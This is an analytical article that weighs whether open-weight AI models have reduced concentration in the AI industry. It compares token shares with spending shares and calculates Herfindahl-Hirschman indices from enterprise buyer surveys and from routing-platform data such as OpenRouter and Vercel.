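# Have open-weight models reduced concentration in the AI industry? The market-share evidence

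## What would show that open-weight models have reduced concentration?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A closed model runs only on services that its developer operates or licenses, so customers can use it but don't get a copy. Anthropic's Claude is closed, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models. Companies, academics and governments have argued for several years over whether such releases reduce the dominance of a few large firms in the AI industry. Supporters cite how much people now use open-weight models, while sceptics cite which companies receive the money. Both sets of figures can be true, so the argument depends largely on what one means by concentration and what would count as a reduction.

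"Open" here means only that a model's weights can be downloaded. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source is stricter and also requires an account of the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes one.

### How customers reach a model

Most business software uses a model through an API, which sends a request to a hosted model and returns the answer. The customer pays by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. The developer of a closed model sets that price, whereas any firm with suitable machines can load an open-weight model and sell access to it, usually subject to a licence. Routing platforms such as OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway pass requests to many developers' models through a single API, which makes it easy to switch between models.

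A customer can also self-host, running the model on its own or rented machines. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out that this keeps the customer's data away from the developer and makes the model's use harder to monitor. Self-hosted use is also harder to count because no model seller has a record of it.

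A model's share of the tokens that a market or platform processes (token share) can differ enormously from its share of the money spent (spend share). In the Axios article *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, an AI investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries and leave perhaps 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. In the same article, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less on routine tasks. If both numbers are right and a cheap query costs $1, 95 cheap queries bring in $95 and five expensive ones bring in $250, or 72% of the total. The frontier labs (the developers of the most capable closed models) could therefore keep most of the revenue even if the investor's forecast came true. With a tenfold price difference, they would keep 34%.

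### How a release could lower concentration

The reason to expect concentration is the high cost of developing AI models. NTIA's chapter on *Competition, Innovation, and Research* compares them to television shows and books, which cost a lot to make and very little to copy. GPT-4 cost OpenAI around $100 million to train. A firm that sells many copies can spend more on its next model, and rivals that sell few drop out. Spending was already unequal in 2024, when Meta expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in a single year, while the US government's proposed national research resource was to get $2.6 billion over six years.

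Publishing a model's weights lets other firms start from the finished product. Rival hosts can sell the same model, and none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, because customers can buy the identical model from another host. Newcomers can build on the weights without paying for the training. NTIA adds that a closed developer may cut off API access to a start-up that threatens it, a risk that start-ups avoid by holding the weights themselves. Customers who could plausibly move to an open-weight model can also bargain for a better price on a closed one, and if they never switch, market-share figures won't reflect that benefit.

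But competition among hosts takes away the revenue that would otherwise fund the next model, and NTIA cites academics who note that open developers generally lack the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their models. So there can be fierce competition in serving existing models and very little in making new ones. NTIA expected roughly this in 2024, when it thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the market for advanced models and more likely to make the market for applications built on them competitive.

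### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the three-firm share, the combined share of the three largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms.

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms has an HHI close to zero. In an invented market of four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the three-firm share is 90% and the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the shares were 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the three-firm share would still be 90%, but the HHI would be 5,200, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest firm. Small firms have little effect on the HHI. If the last 10% of the original market belonged to ten firms with 1% each, the HHI would drop only to 2,910, so a survey that groups minor sellers together as "other" loses little.

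US antitrust agencies use the HHI to screen mergers. Under the 2010 guidelines of the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market below 1,500 was unconcentrated, one between 1,500 and 2,500 was moderately concentrated, and one above 2,500 was highly concentrated. The 2023 guidelines returned the threshold for "highly concentrated" to 1,800, its level in the 1982 guidelines. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with a market share over 30%. A market of five equal firms has an HHI of 2,000, which is moderately concentrated under the 2010 guidelines but highly concentrated under the 2023 ones.

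After the change of administration, FTC chairman Ferguson (2025) confirmed in *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to staff, that the 2023 version stays in effect until the agencies adopt revisions. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes it as still shaping merger review. The thresholds are a test for mergers, and most changes in AI market share don't come from mergers, so here the thresholds give only a rough sense of what counts as high and how big a change deserves attention.

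Market share can be measured in tokens or in revenue. The Department of Justice guidelines of 2010 normally used revenue, since it reflects a firm's real ability to offer something customers want. But they made an exception that fits open-weight models rather well. Where a unit of a cheap product can replace a unit of an expensive one, unit sales may be the better measure, because a cheap new product can matter a great deal if it reduces the revenue of older products, even if it earns little itself. Token share is therefore the better guide if tokens from open-weight models replace ones that customers would have bought from a frontier lab, but it is little guide to the labs' position if those tokens go to work that nobody would have paid a frontier lab to do.

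Whether customers would switch after a price rise also determines which models belong in the same market. According to Axios, businesses can send routine coding and summarising to cheap models and keep premium ones for their hardest problems. If customers with hard problems would stay with premium models even after a price rise, models for those problems form a separate market. Open-weight models could then take all of the routine work without reducing concentration in that market.

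Self-hosting creates another difficulty because an index built from sales records doesn't capture it. Suppose two closed sellers have 60% and 40% of sales, which gives an HHI of 5,200. If half of each seller's customers leave to run open-weight models on their own machines, the sellers lose half their business, but the HHI is still 5,200 because they still split the remaining sales 60 to 40.

### Share, concentration and cause

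The debate tends to treat three separate questions as one: whether open-weight models' share has grown, whether the market has become less concentrated, and whether open-weight models caused the change. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The shares in this table are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closed firm A | 30% | 40% |
| Closed firm B | 30% | 20% |
| Closed firm C | 20% | 5% |
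| Open-weight developer D | 10% | 30% |
| Open-weight developer E | 10% | 5% |
| Open-weight share | 20% | 35% |
| Three-firm share | 80% | 90% |
| HHI | 2,400 | 2,950 |

Open-weight models have gained 15 points of share, but the market has become more concentrated on both measures. Developer D took its customers from the weaker firms while the leader extended its lead.

Something like developer D may already exist. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who holds power among open models, suggests that DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, could signal a new consolidation. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites data from Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, showing that about 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads there. Downloads are a poor measure of use and an even worse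 measure of sales, but they suggest that open models can be concentrated too.

It is harder to show that open-weight models caused a fall in concentration than to measure the fall. Suppose one closed firm has 60% of a market, another closed firm has 20%, and open-weight models from a single developer have the remaining 20%. The second closed firm then ships a better product, and the closed firms end up with 40% each. The HHI falls from 4,400 to 3,600, though open-weight models had no obvious part in the change. Open-weight models can also affect competition without moving the index, as when the leader cuts its prices because customers are threatening to switch to one, and the customers stay. The ideal comparison would be with an industry in which nobody had released any weights. Nobody can observe that industry, so the evidence on cause is bound to be indirect, such as the timing of price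 cuts or records of which customers switched and to what.

The 2010 guidelines noted that even a highly concentrated market can be very competitive if shares change a lot over short periods as firms bring out better offers. A single HHI reading would not show those changes.

### Which layer of the industry?

The discussion so far has covered only the firms that develop models. Cloud providers and the chipmakers that supply them form the layers below, and applications form the layer above. Each layer has its own market shares and HHI.

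The choice of layer can change the answer even when the sales are the same. Suppose closed firms A and B have 40% and 30% of a market, and six independent hosts split the other 30% equally, all selling the same open-weight model. If those sales are counted as the model developer's, the HHI is 3,400. If each host is counted separately, with 5%, the HHI is 2,650. The lower figure is a better guide to today's prices, because the developer can't stop the hosts from undercutting one another. For judging who will decide what the next model is like and whether outsiders can download it, 3,400 is more useful.

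Concentration could fall among developers without falling among the companies that supply computing power. Running an open-weight model takes computing power, and a self-hosting company that doesn't own machines must rent them, often from the same cloud providers that sell closed models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate that business, as NTIA noted. Models and computing power are complements, so cheaper models tend to increase demand for machines. The big suppliers seem to understand this. When Meta opened a model to commercial use in 2023, Microsoft supported it despite the possible harm to OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson said that a choice of models would help the company remain the go-to cloud for AI work. Nvidia and Microsoft both signed a public letter in favour of open weights in 2026, and Axios, in *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, judged that they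 probably see open models as a source of demand.

Some supporters count this movement of value as a benefit. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), a submission to NTIA, argued that open models increase competition among model developers and distribute value creation to other layers. This would disperse value if it went to thousands of application companies, but much less so if it went to three cloud providers.

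### The two positions

The present debate starts from texts published in 2023 and 2024. The summary of the NTIA report stated the supporters' position most plainly, saying that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". The report's chapter on competition, described above, is much more cautious, so both sides can quote the report. Mozilla makes the supporters' case for 2026. It argues that open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones at a lower price, and that a shortage of good tooling is mainly what holds them back in production. If that is right, buyers should shift work to open-weight models as the tooling improves, and the frontier labs should then lose share of spending or cut prices to keep it. New developers and hosts should keep appearing, and the HHI should fall when measured by spending as well as by tokens.

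The best-known sceptics are David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who wrote the 2023 paper *Open (For Business)* and a 2024 article in *Nature* on the same subject. *Open (For Business)*, which NTIA quotes at some length, argues that the cost of computing is a serious barrier to reusing even the most open systems. It also observes that technology companies which once fought open source came to embrace it as a way to entrench their dominance, because they set the standards and outsiders supply free labour. NTIA itself worried that open weights could create a perception of more competition while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. If this view is right, spending will stay with a few firms or move to cloud providers and chipmakers, however fast the use of open-weight models grows. A handful of developers will also hold the open share,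 and some of them will stop releasing weights once openness has served its purpose.

Supporters and sceptics disagree less than they seem to. Mozilla itself told NTIA in 2024, citing the three sceptics, that openness alone would not create a more competitive ecosystem. A rising token share is consistent with both positions, so the figure supporters cite most often does the least to decide between them. Share of spending is better evidence, but revenue growth alone is not enough, because a firm whose revenue triples while its market quadruples loses a quarter of its share. Axios points out that OpenAI and Anthropic massively increased their revenues after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, but that doesn't show whether their shares rose or fell. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models account for roughly a third of use and 4% of revenue.

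## What do surveys of business buyers show?

Many of the market-share figures in this debate come from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has surveyed business buyers of AI since 2023. According to its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), open-weight models handle 19% of usage but receive 4% of spending, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 95% of what businesses spend on model APIs. Menlo discloses that it has invested in Anthropic, which tops its rankings, and in OpenRouter, whose traffic data it uses.

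### Open models' share since 2023

Menlo Ventures has changed both its survey sample and its measure. Its *2023: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2023) surveyed 453 executives and put closed models at "upwards of 85%" of models in production. The 2024 survey covered IT decision-makers at firms with at least 50 employees, according to The Decoder's *US companies increase AI spending sixfold in one year, study finds*. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed technical staff for a mid-year update, at companies with 5,000 or more employees and at start-ups that had raised at least $5 million. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample again that November.

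| Survey | Respondents | Open models' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 453, US and Europe | up to about 15% | models in production |
| Sept–Oct 2024 | 600, US | 19% | workloads |
| June–July 2025 | 150, enterprises and start-ups | 13% | workloads |
| November 2025 | 495, US | 11% | estimated spending (Menlo now calls it usage) |
| September 2026 | about 400, US | 19% and 4% | tokens and spending |

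Menlo blamed the 2025 decline largely on Meta's Llama, the open model family enterprises used most. Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, and Meta released no major successor that year. Open models also trailed the best closed ones by nine to twelve months and were harder to deploy. Many of the best new open models came from China, and enterprises were reluctant to use Chinese companies' APIs. One respondent had tested Llama and DeepSeek in trial projects, then moved all production work to closed models because the open ones couldn't keep up.

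These explanations are plausible, but the surveys don't really test them. The size of the fall is also uncertain. With 150 respondents, an unweighted percentage near 13% has a margin of error of about five points, and Menlo's shares are even less certain because it weights answers by the scale of each respondent's AI use. The fall from 13% to 11% could easily be noise. The fall from 19% to 11% is less likely to be noise, but it may be a result of the change in measure.

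### Developers' shares and the HHI

Menlo also publishes each large developer's share, which is enough to calculate the HHI. NBC Miami's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024) lists the shares for 2023 and 2024, and Menlo's own reports list the later ones.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 40% | 55% |
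| Google | 7% | 12% | 21% | 9% |
| Meta | 16% | 16% | in "others" | in "others" |
| Mistral | 6% | 5% | in "others" | in "others" |
| Cohere | 3% | 3% | in "others" | in "others" |
| Others | 6% | 6% | 12% | 5% |
| Three-firm share | 78% | 74% | 88% | 95% |
| HHI (approx.) | 2,990 | 2,170 | 2,770 | 4,070 |

The 2024 figure, for example, is 34² + 24² + 16² + 12² + 5² + 3² = 2,166. The calculation leaves out "others", which would add at most 144 points in any year.

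So the market became less concentrated between 2023 and 2024 and much more concentrated after that. Its HHI in 2026 is more than twice the current US threshold of 1,800.

OpenAI's early losses went to other closed developers, not to open-weight ones. Its share fell 16 points in 2024, while Anthropic gained 12 and Google gained five, and both sell closed models. Menlo named Anthropic as the main beneficiary, because some enterprises had switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Meta, the largest open-weight developer, stayed at 16%, and Mistral, a French company that releases some of its models openly, lost a point. The combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

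Over the next year those three gained 18 percentage points of market share from the other sellers, and the decline of open models accounts for roughly eight of them. From 2025 to 2026 Anthropic gained 15 points and OpenAI gained four, while Google lost 12 and the smaller sellers lost seven. Anthropic's rise from 40% to 55% adds 1,425 points to the HHI, while Google's decline subtracts only 360.

### From 19% of tokens to 4% of spending

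The gap between token share and spend share is almost entirely a matter of price. Writing in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives Menlo's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. For every 100 million tokens, 19 million go to open models and 81 million to closed ones:

Open models' spend share = (19 × 0.13) ÷ (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) = 2.47 ÷ 59.17 ≈ 4.2%

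A year earlier, according to 岳, open models had 11% of tokens and 6% of spending. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社) reported in *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) that their average price was then $0.45. Those three numbers imply an average price of about $0.87 for closed models. An open token therefore cost about half as much as a closed one in 2025, and less than a fifth as much in 2026.

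That is why open models could gain usage while losing share of spending. Their token volume grew 22.5-fold in a year, against 12.1-fold for closed models, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). After allowing for the price changes, spending on open models rose about 6.5-fold and spending on closed models nearly tenfold. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows a similar split, with open-weight models receiving 29% of tokens and under 4% of spending on its gateway in June 2026.

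The HHI also depends on whether market share is measured in tokens or spending. If every closed developer charged the same average price, and open developers split tokens among themselves in the same proportions as revenue, the 2026 HHI would be about 3,040 in tokens, compared with 4,070 in spending. Both assumptions are crude, but the market would have to look very different for the HHI to fall below 1,800 on either measure.

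### Concentration among open models

Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, receives 61% of spending on open models, according to 岳. DeepSeek receives 15%, GLM (from the Chinese company Z.ai) 11%, Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. Chinese models account for 89%. These shares give an HHI of about 4,125, so spending on open models is roughly as concentrated as spending on models in general. However, open models receive only 4% of all model spending, so Kimi's share of the total is about 2.4%.

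The leaders changed quickly. In late 2025, Tully and colleagues still had Llama in first place and put Chinese models at about 10% of enterprises' open-model use. The difference between measuring usage and measuring spending can hardly account for a move from 10% to 89%. Whatever made enterprises wary of Chinese models in 2025 did not last. An open-weight leader seems easier to displace than a closed one, which suggests real competition among open developers even though their HHI is high.

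Money spent on a Chinese model does not necessarily go to a Chinese company. 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026) notes that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. According to 观察者网, Cursor uses computing infrastructure from Fireworks, an American firm that runs open-weight models for customers. An index that assigned each sale to the company hosting the model could be much lower than 4,125.

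Cursor entered the market in the way that supporters of open weights hope for, but this is still uncommon. The share of AI builders who further train open-weight models rose from 6% to 10% in a year, according to 观察者网, and 91% of those builders rely on outside partners to do it.

### How far to trust the Menlo series

The 11% figure for 2025 is the least reliable in the series. Menlo Ventures said the shares in its mid-year update measured usage, "not spend". That December, Tully and colleagues put open models at 11% of the market and described their shares as approximate dollars spent. They had asked respondents what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, weighted the answers by scale and compared the results with published financial figures. Menlo's 2026 report calls the same 11% a share of usage, but still treats the 40%, 27% and 21% for the three labs, which come from the same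 survey, as shares of spending.

Perhaps Menlo later estimated tokens separately and got 11% again by coincidence. Open models' share of spending fell either way, from 11% to 4% if the original label was right, or from 6% to 4% if the new one is. The rise in usage from 11% to 19% is less certain, because it may compare answers about workloads with a count of tokens.

It is also unclear whose tokens Menlo counted. 岳 describes the 19% as a share of American enterprises' tokens, while 财联社 describes it as a share of tokens on a platform. That platform can't be OpenRouter alone. Menlo's 2026 report puts agents' traffic on OpenRouter at 130.9 trillion tokens a week, or 80% of the total, so OpenRouter handles about 700 trillion tokens a month. Menlo estimates that open models handle about 2,900 trillion.

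The dollar totals are no more reliable. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found that widely cited figures for 2025 span a 40-fold range, from Menlo's $37 billion for generative AI in US enterprises to Gartner's $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. Menlo now gives $33 billion for 2025, a difference equal to the $4 billion it had previously counted as model training. Market shares can still be right when the totals are wrong, but only if the totals omit the same proportion of spending on open and closed models.

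The 2025 market sizing left out model serving by the big cloud providers and by specialists such as Fireworks, which is how many companies pay for open-weight models. It may also have left out closed models sold through the clouds, so the net effect of the omission is hard to judge. Payment records suggest that the specialist market is small but growing. Ramp, a company that handles business payments, found that 6.1% of its customers with AI spending paid for a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

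Menlo's figures may also leave out self-hosting, although some respondents probably included it when they described their workloads. If unrecorded self-hosting made up a fraction x of the whole market, spread over so many companies that it added nothing to the index, the 2026 HHI would be 4,070 × (1 − x)². Bringing the HHI down to 2,770, the recorded figure for 2025, would take unrecorded self-hosting worth about 17% of the market, which is conceivable. Getting it below 1,800 would take about a third of the market, which would mean that Menlo had missed half as much activity as it recorded.

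A few very heavy users also strongly influence spend shares. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the average enterprise in Menlo's 2026 survey spent about 2.5 times what it had planned for AI, while the median enterprise spent 1.2 times. Ramp's customers differ even more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, cites a median of $136 per employee per year and almost $90,000 at the 99th percentile. A sample of 400 firms would include only about four from that top 1%, and replacing one of them with a firm that preferred a different model could shift the spend shares. Menlo's respondents control more than $4 billion, a little over 2% of the $177 billion that Menlo estimates for the market, so the total depends heavily on Menlo's modelling.

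### Surveys by others

Another venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has invested in OpenAI. Its survey report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of large companies' model spending. Menlo had given it 27% seven weeks earlier. Investors' interests may have played some part in the difference, but the samples also differ. The a16z survey covered 100 companies with at least $500 million in revenue, none of them AI coding start-ups, which are heavy buyers of Anthropic's models. The respondents came from a vendor's database and were not a random sample.

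The two firms disagree about who leads but agree on how concentrated the market is. A 56% share alone adds 3,136 points to the HHI. The a16z respondents expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. That gives a three-firm share of 89% and an HHI of at least 3,457. Wang and colleagues describe an "emerging oligopoly" and contrast it with what many had predicted, that a large number of open and closed competitors would divide the market more evenly.

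Large companies' attitudes seem to have changed too. Early in 2024, 46% of a16z's respondents preferred open models. By January 2026, over a third preferred closed ones, and that preference had grown steadily. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the pace of improvement in closed models, a shortage of AI staff and, to their surprise, data security. Their respondents also said the full costs of running open and closed models were converging. Menlo's fivefold price gap may not contradict this, because the price per token excludes the cost of the engineers and machines that self-hosting requires.

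Open models look much more popular among developers. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. These percentages can't be turned into market shares, because someone who tries Qwen once counts as much as someone who runs it all day. The survey also covered developers worldwide, while Menlo's recent surveys cover mostly American buyers.

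Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones in the same survey. The answers give some support to Mozilla's view that tooling is the obstacle, since 27% of respondents complained of infrastructure costs and 23% of complex deployment, but only 17% said models weren't good enough. Buyers in the Menlo and a16z surveys put more weight on performance. The difference may be because people who choose to work with open models have tasks those models already handle well.

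One academic estimate points in the opposite direction from Menlo's. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the HHI for hosted models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. The paper concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is less urgent.

This series is hard to rely on. Du's data consist of list prices, model characteristics and training costs, none of which record sales. Du acknowledges having to estimate market shares by proxy, but neither tabulates the shares nor explains the proxy. The arithmetic is at least coherent, since a 65% share contributes 65², or 4,225, which is most of the 2023 figure. But DeepSeek's 13% share is far above the 1% that all Chinese models together had in Menlo's 2025 survey. Du also calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated", which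 is correct under the 2010 thresholds but not under the current ones.

Even so, the two series agree about the early years. More than 90% of Du's decline had happened by the first quarter of 2025. After that, Menlo's figures rise sharply, while Du's fall slightly further.

### How each side reads the surveys

Supporters of open weights can argue that the 4% is a sign of success, since a product priced four-fifths below its rivals will never have a large share of spending. At Menlo's average prices, buying the 2,900 trillion monthly tokens from closed developers would cost about $20 billion more per year. Buyers save at most this much, because many would not have bought those tokens at the closed developers' price of $0.70 per million. Supporters can also point out that 81% of the large companies in the a16z survey use or test three or more model families, so shifting work to a cheaper model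 should be fairly easy.

The spending data support the sceptics. The three-firm share of API spending climbed to 95% while open models became cheaper and more widely used, which should not have happened if open weights were breaking up the market for models. Even with several suppliers, few customers move between them. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey, only 11% of builders had switched vendors in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor. The frontier labs are also expanding into applications. According to Menlo's 2026 report, their coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year and now account for about 70% of spending on AI coding tools.

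岳 reports that Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, takes a view between the two. Das thinks the leading labs have a huge advantage because frontier models are hard to build, but that no company's lead is permanent because new models keep arriving. Google's fall from 21% to 9% in one year supports the second point, though the other two labs gained more than Google lost.

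## What does the traffic on model-routing platforms show?

Routing platforms log every request that passes through them, so their data don't depend on surveys of buyers. Open-weight models now handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter and Vercel, but almost two-thirds of the spending on Vercel still goes to Anthropic, by Vercel's estimate. These platforms' customers also aren't typical of the market.

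### OpenRouter's first 100 trillion tokens

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Three of the five authors work at OpenRouter and two at a16z. The data covered billions of requests and included the model, the company running it and the number of input and output tokens, but not the text. The paper counts a model as open if its weights are public, so OpenAI's GPT-OSS models count as open even though OpenAI is a frontier lab.

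Open models' share of all tokens grew to about a third by late 2025. It jumped when developers released strong new models, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and the gains outlasted the release weeks, which suggests that people were doing more than trying them out. Chinese open models had as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and almost 30% in some weeks of 2025. Open models' share later rose far above the roughly 30% at which Aubakirova and colleagues thought it had settled.

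Open-model traffic also became spread across more developers. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-model tokens. A year later, no model had more than about 25%, and five to seven models shared most of the traffic. If no model has more than 25%, the HHI for models can't exceed 2,500, the value for four models with a quarter each. The HHI for developers can be higher because some, like DeepSeek, have several models. Over the whole period, DeepSeek had 43% of the tokens that went to the ten largest open developers, Qwen had 17% and Llama 12%. The HHI for those ten developers was about 2,370, far below the 4,125 implied by Menlo's 2026 figures for spending on open models.

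### Growth on both sides in 2026

Open models had 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens by mid-2026, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the venture investor Tunguz. The percentage covers only tokens from named models, so the share of all traffic could be somewhat different. Chinese developers led. In Tunguz's account, DeepSeek gave way to MiniMax and Kimi around the turn of the year, and then Xiaomi's MiMo, Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hy3 and DeepSeek reshuffled the order again. Arcee is the only American developer Tunguz singles out.

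The models that OpenRouter's customers use most are less capable than the best available. In *model release exhaustion*, Tunguz looked at the models that carried about 80% of named tokens in one week of August. Their token-weighted average score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis was about 23% below the score of the best model available anywhere. They cost about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

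Closed models grew too. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) estimated how many tokens went each week to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The "everything else" column below is the remainder.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four labs' closed models | Everything else | Four labs' share |
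|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four labs' closed models processed 39 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025, but their share of traffic fell by 41 percentage points. Nearly all of that drop came in the last six months, when their volume almost tripled while the volume of all other models grew more than 15-fold. Those other models include closed models from other developers, so open models had at most 77% of the traffic in the July 2026 week.

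Taboga concludes that cheaper models increased total AI use. The estimates are consistent with that but can't prove it, because OpenRouter probably gained many customers in those 18 months, and some of the labs' growth there may be traffic that customers used to send to them directly. But Taboga also cites a case of substitution, in which the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

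The OpenRouter figures for 2026 don't include shares of spending, but we can roughly estimate them from earlier prices. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when closed models had about 80% of tokens and cost an average of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open models. (Taboga calls this a sixfold difference, but it is eightfold.) At those prices, open models received about 3% of spending. If the price ratio was the same when open models had 69% of tokens, they would have received about 22%.

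### Tokens and spending on Vercel

Vercel's index is the most useful source here because it reports both token shares and spend shares every month. It values each request at the developer's list price, ignoring discounts. Its figure for open models counts only four Chinese developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) acknowledges that this figure is conservative. It leaves out Qwen and GPT-OSS, for example, and Kimi when another company hosts it.

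*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open models' share of tokens on Vercel rose from less than 10% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, when they accounted for 14% of spending. Anthropic's share of spending in August comes from *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). The June and July figures come from Vercel, and the price ratios are calculated from the shares.

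| 2026 | Open models' tokens | Open models' spending | Anthropic's spending | Four largest frontier labs' spending | Closed price ÷ open price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | 61% | 95% | about 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% | 89% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% | at most 86% | 7.8 |

The August ratio works out like this:

Closed price ÷ open price = (86 ÷ 44) ÷ (14 ÷ 56) = 1.95 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 7.8

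So a token from an open model cost about one eighth as much as one from a closed model. The last figure for the four labs is an upper bound, because they can't have received any of the 14% that went to open developers.

Figures for the same month can differ between editions of the index. Kitson gives open models' April share as 13%, but Vercel originally reported 11% and warns that it revises past months. A revision of two percentage points would explain very little of the rise to 56%. In October, heise online (2026) reported that open models' share had passed 70% for the first time.

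The increase in open models' share of spending matters more than the increase in their token use, and it began only in July. Until then, DeepSeek had supplied most of the growth at prices so low that open models' share of spending hardly changed. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 then attracted heavy use at more than eleven times DeepSeek's average price. These two models account for the entire rise in open models' share of spending in July. Vercel considers them the first open-weight models to do a meaningful amount of the work that closed models used to do.

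From June to July, the market became less concentrated by tokens but more concentrated by spending. The four largest developers by tokens in June were Anthropic with 32%, Google with 24%, DeepSeek with 22.6% and OpenAI with 10.3%, which puts the HHI at 2,217 or slightly more. In July they were Anthropic with 29.8%, DeepSeek with about 25%, OpenAI with 12.8% and Google with 10.7%, which puts the HHI between about 1,791 and 2,030, depending on the smaller developers' shares. By spending, the HHI rose from at most about 4,320 to at least 4,430 because Anthropic gained four percentage points, even though open models more than doubled their share.

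Google lost the most token share, dropping from 24% to 10.7%. Total token volume grew 59%, so Google's own volume fell by about 29%. Most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek, particularly in personal assistants, where DeepSeek's share more than tripled and Google's fell by more than half. This is the clearest sign in the routing data of an open-weight developer taking work from a frontier lab, although Google was already declining after an unusual surge in April. But almost none of the spending that Google lost went to DeepSeek. The four largest frontier labs together still earned about 28% more through the gateway in July than in June, because total spending rose 37%.

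Vercel's customers often switch models. Switching takes one line of code, and three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix in July. A model's half-life on the platform is now six weeks, according to *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026). But a customer can change models without changing suppliers. Nine in ten teams that used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut back in August, and Kitson reports that more of them moved to Claude Opus 5, at about half the price, than to any other model. Anthropic has received at least 61% of spending on the platform every month since December, even though customers can easily leave.

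### Databricks and larger companies

Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, also has a gateway. Its index draws on more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reported that open models' share of tokens on the gateway rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. If companies that use Databricks are more like Menlo's respondents than OpenRouter's developers are, the rise suggests that open models are spreading well beyond start-ups.

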